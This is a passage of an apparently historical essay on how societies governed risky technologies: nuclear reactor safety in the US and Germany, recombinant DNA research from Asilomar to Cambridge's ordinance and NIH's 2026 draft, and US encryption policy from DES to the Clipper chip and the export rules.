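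In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update of WASH-740, which the nuclear establishment hoped would be more reassuring. The update's worst case was more severe than the original's because reactors had grown. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts it at 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021) reports that the commission also hired a contractor to estimate the odds of a major accident. From the limited operating experience, the contractor could show only that such accidents would happen no more than once in every 500 years of reactor operation. With a thousand reactors, that would allow up to two a year. A second method gave odds so low that the commission's staff called the results useless. The commission did not publish the update or the estimates of the odds.

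### How outsiders reopened the decisions

The first big change came from a court. A new environmental law in 1970 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, but the commission applied it as narrowly as it could, partly because it feared an electricity shortage. In July 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh those effects itself in every case. The judges directly rejected the emergency argument, writing that a power crisis, whether or not it was real, "must not be used to create a blackout of environmental consideration".

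The next dispute was over emergency core cooling. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, a backup system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. Experts had realised in 1966 that a melted core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building, and from then on public safety depended heavily on the backup system. But in small-scale tests in Idaho, much of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. In June 1971 the commission issued interim standards that took effect at once, according to a court ruling in the *Environmental Law Reporter* (1975). Opponents of new plants then repeatedly raised the subject in licensing hearings, until the commission moved it to a single national hearing that ran from January 1972 to July 1973.

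The safety panel (ACRS) stayed away. Its chairman told the commission in a letter that the panel's advice should reach the public only in written reports that all members agreed on (ACRS, 1972). Anderson's reform had made the panel's conclusions public but had not required its members to answer questions, so the commission's staff and contractors had to answer them. Daniel Ford, co-author of a critique by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of sceptical academics, was one of the questioners. Cross-examination and internal documents showed that specialists on the commission's staff and at its Oak Ridge laboratory had doubted the interim standards. Two staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had argued against the standards in writing. Opponents accused the commission of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with it.

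In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for fuel cladding in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Larger tests a few years later found that the fuel stayed cooler than the safety calculations predicted. The critics had been right that the commission lacked the evidence for its confidence, but they were probably too pessimistic about the hardware. Without the hearing, outsiders would have had to trust the commission about both the evidence and the hardware.

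The hidden update came out in 1973 too. The commission had refused to give it to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but gave way when Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened to sue. By then the commission had hired Norman Rasmussen of MIT to calculate the odds of an accident properly, and its general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey most strongly resisted estimating deaths, saying, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." In 1956, as the Joint Committee's staff director, Ramey had fought the commission for the Fermi 1 letter. His change of side suggests that his position depended more on the office he held than on his personal views.

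Rasmussen expected to confirm the usual belief that a core would melt about once in a million years of operation. In his draft of August 1974, he estimated once in 17,000 years and identified the main causes as small leaks and human error, rather than the giant pipe breaks that regulators had been arguing about. The calculations had serious flaws, and in January 1979 regulators partly disowned the report.

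By 1974 supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Anderson had suggested separating the two roles in 1956, and the commission had answered that a separate regulator would struggle to hire good engineers. On 11 October 1974 President Ford signed the law that broke up the commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and an energy research agency took over promotion. That agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

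On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's study had predicted this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error. President Carter gave the inquiry to twelve outsiders under John Kemeny, a mathematician who ran Dartmouth College, and Congress let them compel testimony. They found that the radiation released would have little or no effect on health. They also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, and that an engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues about it, but nobody passed the warning on to Three Mile Island. The inquiry also found traces of the old promotional outlook in the NRC. Separating the agencies was worthwhile, but the new regulator had inherited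 much of its staff and its habits from the old one.

The industry responded by setting up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which works largely out of public view. Trout describes it as very effective, and says it once helped to remove two of a utility's top executives by showing their board and the NRC the warnings the executives had ignored. The case is a useful exception because it shows that confidential criticism can work when the critics can take it to people with authority over those they are criticising.

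### Germany, March 2011

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, but three months before the accident Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years. On 15 March Merkel announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut for three months. An eighth was already out of service.

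This moratorium was an executive act. Merkel agreed it with the premiers of the states that had reactors, without a vote in parliament, and the states' ministries issued the orders under a clause of the nuclear law meant for dangerous plants. The case for it was that Fukushima had shown a rich, technically advanced country losing control of its reactors, and that a short pause to check assumptions is easy to reverse. But nothing about the German reactors had changed since 10 March, and an important state election was twelve days away. According to leaked minutes, the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the decision to the election in a meeting with industry, though he disputed the minutes.

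RWE, which owned two of the reactors, sued the state of Hesse. In February 2013 an administrative court in Kassel ruled the orders unlawful because the ministry had not let the company comment first and had not shown the danger that the law required. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December on the first ground. Hesse had time to ask RWE for comments, since it issued its orders a week after the tsunami.

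By then parliament had taken over. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power. An ethics commission, whose members included bishops, professors and business people, still recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June parliament voted 513 to 79 to do so. The eight closed reactors never restarted, and the last of the other nine shut in April 2023. In 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the law, accepting that a legislature may respond to a change in the risks the public will tolerate, even without new technical findings. But it required compensation for some wasted investment and lost production rights under the 2011 law, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. RWE had claimed a separate €235 million for the moratorium.

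The larger costs are harder to measure. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data to estimate what replaced the closed reactors' output, and found that it was mostly coal plants and imports. In the 2019 version of their study, they put the cost at $12 billion a year, including about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they put it at €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths, and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk of accidents for the closures to be worthwhile.

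The 2002 law would have closed many of the same reactors within a decade or so, so the estimated harm from the 2011 decision is smaller when compared with that law than with the 2010 extension. Defenders of the phase-out also say it sped up investment in wind and solar power, which the study assumes would have happened anyway. The deaths are estimated from models of how pollution spreads and affects people, since nobody can identify the victims. Still, a government that closes reactors while it has spare coal capacity should expect some harm of this kind, though nobody could have worked out the amount in four days. That is a fair reason to limit an emergency order to a pause and leave anything longer to parliament. Germany did roughly this, but without the hearing.

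### The American orders of 2025

President Trump's energy emergency of January 2025 concerned a shortage of power, not the safety of reactors. On 23 May he signed four orders to speed up nuclear construction, aiming to quadruple capacity by 2050. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he criticised the NRC for guarding against remote risks without weighing the drawbacks of doing so. He told it to decide on new reactors within eighteen months, reconsider its radiation limits, and finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to shrink its safety panel to the minimum that the law requires. This was the panel whose letter the old commission had withheld in 1956. The order relied on the president's general authority and invoked no emergency statute, so describing the shortage as an emergency contributed more to these changes than the legal powers that came with the declaration.

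In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving any of the legal grounds for removal. When government funding later lapsed and the NRC stopped normal operations, an alert on its website listed work under the order among the "critical activities" that would continue.

Wanting faster reviews was reasonable. Reviews had often taken years and cost companies many millions of dollars, and the German estimates show that doing without nuclear power can also kill people. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed a law to speed up the NRC. The NRC was getting faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, whose design is distantly related to Fermi 1's, in about eighteen months instead of the 27 first planned. That weakens the argument that speed required taking decisions away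 from the NRC.

Another of the May orders had the Department of Energy, rather than the NRC, authorise a group of privately built test reactors, and set a goal of getting at least three of them to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department inherited the old commission's role of promoting nuclear power, which Congress had separated from the role of regulating it in 1974. For these reactors, the order recombined the two. In January 2026 the American broadcaster NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety rules for them, cut hundreds of pages, and shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public. The 1957 requirements for published advice and a public hearing apply only to NRC licences. A company that wants to sell such a reactor commercially will still need an NRC licence, but Executive Order 14300 instructs the NRC not to revisit risks that the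 department has already addressed.

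## Recombinant DNA from 1974: scientists' rules and a city's vote

Gene-splicing experts announced their doubts themselves and stopped some of their own experiments, whereas nuclear officials had kept their experts' doubts about reactors private until outsiders forced their disclosure.

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 this was fairly easy, because certain enzymes cut DNA at precise points, and one of them leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any DNA cut the same way. A researcher could splice a piece of toad DNA into a plasmid (a small loop of DNA that bacteria often pass to each other) and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copied the toad DNA every time it divided. Researchers usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

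Fears of an accident began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971. He wanted to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned to object that if the bacteria escaped and settled in somebody's gut, they might spread the genes of a cancer virus from person to person. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes Pollack calling this a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Nobody knew whether SV40 caused cancer in people. Berg postponed the experiment, although the millions of people who had received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 showed no sign of extra cancers.

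### The pause and the meeting at Asilomar

At a conference in June 1973, biologists heard that a Californian team had spliced two plasmids together. They voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to take charge. In April 1974 he and six colleagues he had chosen met for a day at MIT. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

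In July they and four others published a letter in which they asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of work: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force, but unlike Szilard's pact among physicists, it held until the biologists met again.

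They met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, about 90 of them American and nearly all of them molecular biologists. Four lawyers and sixteen journalists attended, and the journalists promised to publish nothing until the meeting ended. Few of those present had experience of epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had such experience, asked members of the panel on plasmids to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience.

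David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by telling participants to concentrate on hazards rather than benefits, though he excluded biological warfare. He said recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology there was for that purpose, but "this meeting is not designed to deal with that question". Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that the plasmid panel had drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. The organisers left it out of the final statement.

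The organisers' main idea was to require more physical and biological containment for riskier experiments. At the lowest level of physical containment, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Biological containment, which Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, promoted at the meeting, meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs, had to wait. Since nobody could measure the risks, the risk rankings were educated guesses, so the organisers wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

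On the third evening, the lawyers described how courts might treat an injured laboratory worker, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. By noon the next day, most participants had voted for it by a show of hands, with four or five against. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who voted no, objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

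The day after the meeting ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, but a company spending its own money could ignore them. A committee made up mostly of researchers now made decisions that individual researchers used to make for themselves. NIH also both funded the research and wrote its safety rules, a combination of roles much like the one that had discredited the Atomic Energy Commission.

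### Cambridge decides for itself

In February 1976 Harvard placed a notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* classifieds for a public meeting about plans to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice did not mention that the space was for recombinant DNA work at the P3 containment level. Few people came, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025).

Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory. Some were close to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of the protests against the Vietnam War. Its Boston members had sent an open letter to Asilomar demanding public participation in such decisions, but the conference never formally discussed it. The Harvard dissenters invited a city councillor to a Harvard meeting, and on 8 June a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". The story reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed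 fighting the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a car park.

Vellucci opened hearings on 23 June, the day NIH issued its guidelines. He asked whether a maximum-security laboratory in an empty part of the country would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of its most crowded cities. He also asked the dean of Harvard's public health school, who lived in nearby Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean conceded he would sympathise with Vellucci. Scheffler argues that the hearings turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health, a subject on which Massachusetts cities had broad legal powers. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created an Experimentation Review Board and later extended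 the moratorium.

James Sullivan, Cambridge's city manager, set out the board's membership and powers in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had no opinion on it. He had also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Instead he appointed nine residents from different walks of life, including the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a nun who helped to run a hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse and a specialist in infectious disease. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People, also served. Sullivan asked the board only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city.

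The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing both sides, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The board's standard was that the research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt".

In January 1977 the board reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under NIH's guidelines with some additions. It considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its charge, but objected to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" settling questions of risk and benefit on their own. Its members, who had never had to worry about universities losing grants or staff, thought their independence had mattered.

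The council passed the board's proposals into law on 7 February. Vellucci first tried to ban the research completely, Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, reported, and when that failed he joined a 9–0 vote in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) added these rules to NIH's:

- P3 experiments had to use weakened bacteria of a grade that NIH had certified.
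- Laboratories had to train all their staff, try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- Each university's safety committee needed a technician and a community member whom the city had approved.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their facilities.
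- Nobody could do P4 work in Cambridge at all.

The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both admired the board's work. Wald's praise is stronger evidence that the process was fair, because his side lost. But the process also disrupted some research. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade work that NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared delays, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory.

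After half a year's delay, Cambridge's board ended up very close to NIH's position. The city mainly gained enforcement by a body that did not fund the research and better protection for technicians, who would have been the first to fall ill. Residents also had a reason to believe assurances that the research was safe, because people with nothing to gain from it had checked them.

### Why Congress left the rules to NIH

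Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have given control to a national commission with a non-scientist majority and also covered companies. Universities and biologists lobbied hard against it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, regretted it and had been campaigning against any legislation since 1975, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and no federal law followed.

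New evidence supported the lobbyists. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections, whose absence from Asilomar Anderson had noted, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. They concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist who had wanted tighter restrictions than Berg's in 1974, had already told NIH that he no longer saw a danger in work with this strain. But some Falmouth participants later wrote to NIH that the meeting had not agreed on whether the strain could pass its new genes to hardier bacteria. The evidence justified looser rules for most experiments, but it was not quite as complete as the lobbyists suggested.

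NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and kept loosening them. It also put more non-scientists on its advisory committee, including Krimsky. In 1979 NIH researchers reported a test of something close to the accident Pollack had imagined. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* plasmids, then gave mice the bacteria by mouth and by injection, and the mice did not become infected.

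Doing that experiment earlier could have settled a good deal, but it was among the kinds of work the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone. Fredrickson notes that the biologists at Asilomar knew the answers they needed would have to come from the experiments they were restricting. A moratorium on research can therefore prolong the ignorance that justified it, unless someone plans the safety tests at the same time.

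### Did self-governance work?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a success because research resumed, the techniques produced insulin and other drugs, and no epidemic followed. The lack of an epidemic is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the bacteria were nearly harmless, none would have occurred even without rules. Fredrickson, who ran NIH from 1975 to 1981 and had good reason to defend its record, insists that nobody should judge the conference by the absence of disaster.

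A better argument is that the scientists corrected their own mistake. They overestimated the danger, wrote that their estimate was a guess, and loosened the rules when it proved wrong. The Atomic Energy Commission had underestimated risks and hidden the studies that might have corrected its error. Biologists also chose to raise the alarm, though it did them some harm.

Critics reply that the scientists kept control by deciding which questions counted. In an email quoted by the campaign group Biosafety Now, Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, described Asilomar as "an inherently political event", designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. On this view, the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because any of those would have brought in other people with a claim to decide. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*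 that the meeting's legacy lies less in any specific rule than in this model of scientists governing themselves, which has become "near-mythic".

The sequence of events supports Wright. The 1974 letter had already asked NIH to write the rules, and NIH was the main sponsor of the conference. Most participants were also unaware of a commercial interest. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg was horrified to discover that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. If this had come out, Cobb thinks, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

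Some of the narrowing, however, has an innocent explanation. Participants needed three and a half days to reach a rough agreement about bacteria, and might have reached none if they had also had to discuss war and profit. Krimsky suggested that the organisers could have sought nominations from public health bodies and invited environmental and workers' groups, but admitted that they would have risked losing control of the issues. Cambridge's experience makes that risk look smaller, because its residents took on a technical question, heard people who wanted a total ban, and produced workable rules in a few months. But Sullivan had narrowed their question too, which may partly explain their success.

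Biological weapons were the most serious omission. Before Asilomar, the Soviet Union had started a secret programme, known as Ferment, to develop weapons with recombinant DNA, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. Meselson, who had helped to persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons, knew more about the subject than almost any other biologist, but he was not at the conference. A sentence about weapons in the conference's statement would probably have changed little, since the Soviet government broke the treaty against biological weapons that it had signed in 1972 and that came into force a month after Asilomar. The omission matters more because it shows a limit of containment, which protects against accidents in laboratories whose staff want to be safe but could not stop a government from making dangerous organisms on purpose.

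The scientists did fairly well at answering the question they set themselves. But the critics are right that the scientists alone chose that question, and nobody outside the profession had the power to add another until the city of Cambridge used its own powers to do so.

### How local rules came to suit companies

Local rules multiplied as federal rules loosened, and about ninety communities around Boston had their own by 2024. Scheffler shows that biotechnology companies came to want these local rules. NIH's guidelines did not bind private firms, so a company arriving in a town with no rules could set off the argument again. In 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville came to question the Genetics Institute, a firm planning a laboratory there, and the city refused it a permit. The firm then met protests in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

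Biogen, another young company, chose Cambridge in 1980. Its vice president for finance reasoned that the city had already had its fight over recombinant DNA. By then the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance, and Biogen helped to revive it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a yearly permit review because it was about to spend millions on the site. The council agreed to an annual inspection instead. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer to city officials, which no federal rule would have required.

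Later, banks and landlords asked for proof that a firm had passed the city's review before they would lend or lease to it. An industry association promoted Cambridge's ordinance as a model for other towns, in a version that gave the power of approval to local boards of health rather than to public hearings. This resembles the ratchet effect, except that the regulated companies did much to keep the rules in place.

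Scheffler's evidence shows that firms valued predictable rules, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the rules made the industry grow. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT whatever the city required. The industry also flourished in California, where Genentech and Cetus looked for towns that would leave them alone, and at first it grew faster there.

### The draft policy of 2026

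On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. It would cover all biomedical laboratory research that involves known or potential risks to human health from natural germs, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins or prions. The existing guidelines apply according to how a researcher made an organism, so they leave out dangerous natural viruses and cover much harmless gene splicing. The draft is based more on what the organism could do. Research that makes germs more dangerous comes under a separate White House policy issued in July 2026.

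NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules in a table. Under the proposed rules, institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that they do not send to NIH. At present, people have to file freedom of information requests for the reports that NIH holds. But one member of an institution's safety committee could approve some lower-risk work alone, which the current guidelines forbid. That would save time but could bypass the outside members that every committee must have.

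NIH consulted far more widely than Asilomar's organisers did. It held six regional listening sessions and some smaller meetings before writing the draft, and took comments online throughout. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), anyone could then respond to the draft, anonymously if they wished, until 19 October 2026. NIH has to consider the comments, but it decides what to do with them. NIH also asked how to encourage institutions that receive no NIH money to follow the policy, because the draft, like the guidelines of 1976, would not bind them.

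## Encryption from 1975: secret expertise and demands for government access

On 17 March 1975, less than three weeks after the biologists left Asilomar, the US National Bureau of Standards published a proposed method for scrambling computer data. Outsiders found the method hard to judge because most Americans who knew how to make and break codes worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), and the law forbade them to discuss their work. The biologists, by contrast, had argued about their own experiments in front of reporters.

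Encryption turns a readable message into gibberish using a procedure, called an algorithm, and a key, which in a computer is a string of bits (ones and zeros). Anyone with the right key can turn the gibberish back into the message. In a good system the algorithm can be public, and only the key has to stay secret. An attacker who can't find a shortcut has to try one key after another, and each bit added to the key doubles the number of keys to try.

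Governments treated encryption as a weapon because codebreaking had served as one in the Second World War, when the British and Americans read German and Japanese messages. Their successors wanted other countries to keep using codes they could break. American law listed encryption equipment as a munition, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence. But the NSA had to protect American communications as well as read foreign ones. These duties conflicted because a code that protects an American bank will also protect anyone else who uses it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them.

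### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards wanted one encryption algorithm for all the government's unclassified data. After two public calls for proposals, it chose a design from IBM, which had begun the work for a bank that wanted to protect its cash machines. The bureau had few cryptography experts, so it asked the NSA to check the design. The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, became official in 1977.

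IBM's algorithm was public, but the company would not fully explain how it chose the numbers in the "S-boxes", eight tables that stop an attacker from working out the key with simple algebra. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), IBM said that the NSA's tests had turned up something sensitive and that the agency had asked it to keep quiet. Some critics suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. The committee's staff found no tampering. They concluded that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. The full study was classified, so the critics could not check these findings.

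They got a proper explanation sixteen years later. Around 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then tracks how those differences carry through. The machine combines both messages with the same key, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them at the entrance to an S-box. The differences in the S-box's output then give clues to the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well, and *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explained why. Coppersmith had helped to design the S-boxes at IBM, where the team knew about the attack by 1974 and chose the numbers in the S-boxes to resist it. After talks with the NSA they kept their reasons secret, because publishing them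 would have revealed a technique that worked against many other codes.

Accounts differ on how much the NSA improved IBM's design. In a common version, the agency secretly repaired it. Coppersmith gives most of the credit to IBM, as did the Senate staff. The NSA's internal history, Thomas Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, gives the agency a larger part in strengthening the S-boxes. In all of these accounts, the suspicion of a trapdoor was wrong and the secret experts had made the algorithm better.

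The suspicion about the key was much better founded. Johnson records that the NSA wanted to cut its length from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. At a workshop in 1976, bureau officials said that trying them all on their existing machines would take 17,000 years. One scientist there argued that by 1990 a special machine costing $72 million could try them all in a day.

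In March 1998 a Justice Department official still told senators that trying every key took too long to help the police, since decrypting one message had taken 14,000 computers four months. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a DES key with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The machine tried 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours, or about 17.7 quadrillion keys. That is roughly a quarter of the total, while an average search would cover half. Trying every key would have taken nine and a half days. At the same speed, trying every key would have taken less than an hour for the 48-bit length that the NSA had wanted, and more than six years for a 64-bit length.

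In the NSA's defence, most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted had expected DES to be safe for five to ten years, and it probably was. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reports that Richard George, who had been on one of the NSA's evaluation teams, told a conference that year that they never expected the standard to last so long, so nobody had planned for a longer key. The government renewed DES in 1983, 1988 and 1993, and those renewals look worse than the original choice because outsiders had by then been publishing the arithmetic for years. The government chose the replacement, adopted in 2001, through an open international competition in which the entrants attacked each other's designs and a Belgian team won.

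### Pressure on researchers, 1977–81

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, leading critics of DES, showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that others were tapping. British government mathematicians had already discovered much the same method, but kept it secret until 1997. University research on codes had suddenly become important, and the NSA did not control it.

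In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to a society of electrical engineers, warning that papers at its conferences might break the arms export rules. The Senate staff found that Meyer had acted alone and that the government had not harassed anyone. But they also found the rules so vague that they discouraged research. The NSA had asked to review grant proposals on codes, and the National Science Foundation agreed because it thought no other part of the government had the expertise.

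A 1951 law lets the government issue secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose their inventions. In 1978 the government issued one for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and another for a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Neither invention relied on classified information. The inventors complained to the press, Davida's university backed him, and the government lifted both orders within months.

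In 1979 Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, took the unusual step of warning publicly that open research could help foreign governments fix their codes and expose weaknesses in American ones. A committee that included university representatives and the NSA's top lawyer recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, and the author could refuse. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented. The arrangement resembled the physicists' committee of 1940, except that the reviewers now worked for an agency with an interest in keeping other people's codes weak. Because authors could refuse, the reviews did little harm, but there is little public evidence that they protected anything.

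### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s ordinary computers could run encryption that the police had no realistic way of breaking. On 16 April 1993, seven weeks after terrorists bombed the World Trade Center, the Clinton administration proposed a chip for telephones, called Clipper, that would encrypt calls but let the police in. It used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key. It was supposed to work like this:

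1. Two telephones agree on a new key for each call.
2. The chip encrypts the call with that key. It also sends a short block of data containing the chip's serial number and a locked copy of the call's key.
3. Police with legal authority for a wiretap record the call and read the serial number.
4. Two government agencies each hold half of the key that unlocks the copy. They release the halves, and the police put them together and decrypt the call.

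The case for Clipper was stronger than its reputation suggests. American courts approved only about a thousand criminal wiretaps a year, but the police used them against drug gangs and organised crime, where witnesses are scarce. Louis Freeh, who ran the FBI from September 1993, later cited Ramzi Yousef, the planner of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, whose laptop held encrypted files about a plot to blow up airliners. Supporters could also argue that Clipper gave the police no new power, since they would still need a court's approval, and that it protected callers much better than DES.

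Use of the Clipper chip was voluntary, so a careful criminal could use something else. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone whose keys the American government held. The NSA had designed and classified the algorithm, but it let five outside experts inspect it, and they found no weakness. The government asked for comments and received about 320, nearly all of them hostile. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T tested a related device that the NSA had lent him and found that the receiving chip used a code only 16 bits long to check the block of data that police needed for decryption. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, and then communicate with encryption that the police could not break. Few people outside the government ever bought the telephones.

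When the NSA declassified the algorithm in 1998, outsiders found no trapdoor in it either. The fault was in the access system, and an outsider had found it as soon as he was allowed to test the system.

### The 1996 report and the export rules

Officials had often told critics of their encryption policy that seeing the classified evidence would change their minds. Congress had the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, test this claim. Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state, chaired a committee of sixteen, thirteen of whom got security clearances and received classified briefings. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that those thirteen concluded the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information, which mattered for particular operations but not for understanding the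 main choices. Their conclusion is unusually good evidence about official secrecy because they had seen both the public and the classified evidence and didn't work for the agencies. The whole committee judged that wider use of encryption would on balance do more good than harm, even though it would make some investigations harder.

The export rules took longer to change. Companies could easily export products only if their keys were very short, usually 40 bits. A machine as fast as EFF's could try every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program. Officials told him it was a munition and he would need a licence. Justice Department lawyers had warned the White House in 1978 that using the arms rules to stop people publishing ideas about codes was unconstitutional.

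Bernstein sued in 1995. The next year a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech, and then that the licensing rules violated the First Amendment. The government meanwhile moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The law behind Commerce's export rules had expired in 1994, and President Clinton had kept the rules in force by declaring a national emergency. The limits on encryption therefore now depended on an emergency declaration. An appeals court sided with Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case.

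The larger panel never decided Bernstein's case. In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption to most countries after a single technical review, and let people publish source code on the internet if they notified officials. Bernstein's case contributed to the change, as did software companies that were losing sales abroad. By then more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules. Whether American intelligence lost much as a result is still secret.

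### Costs that came later

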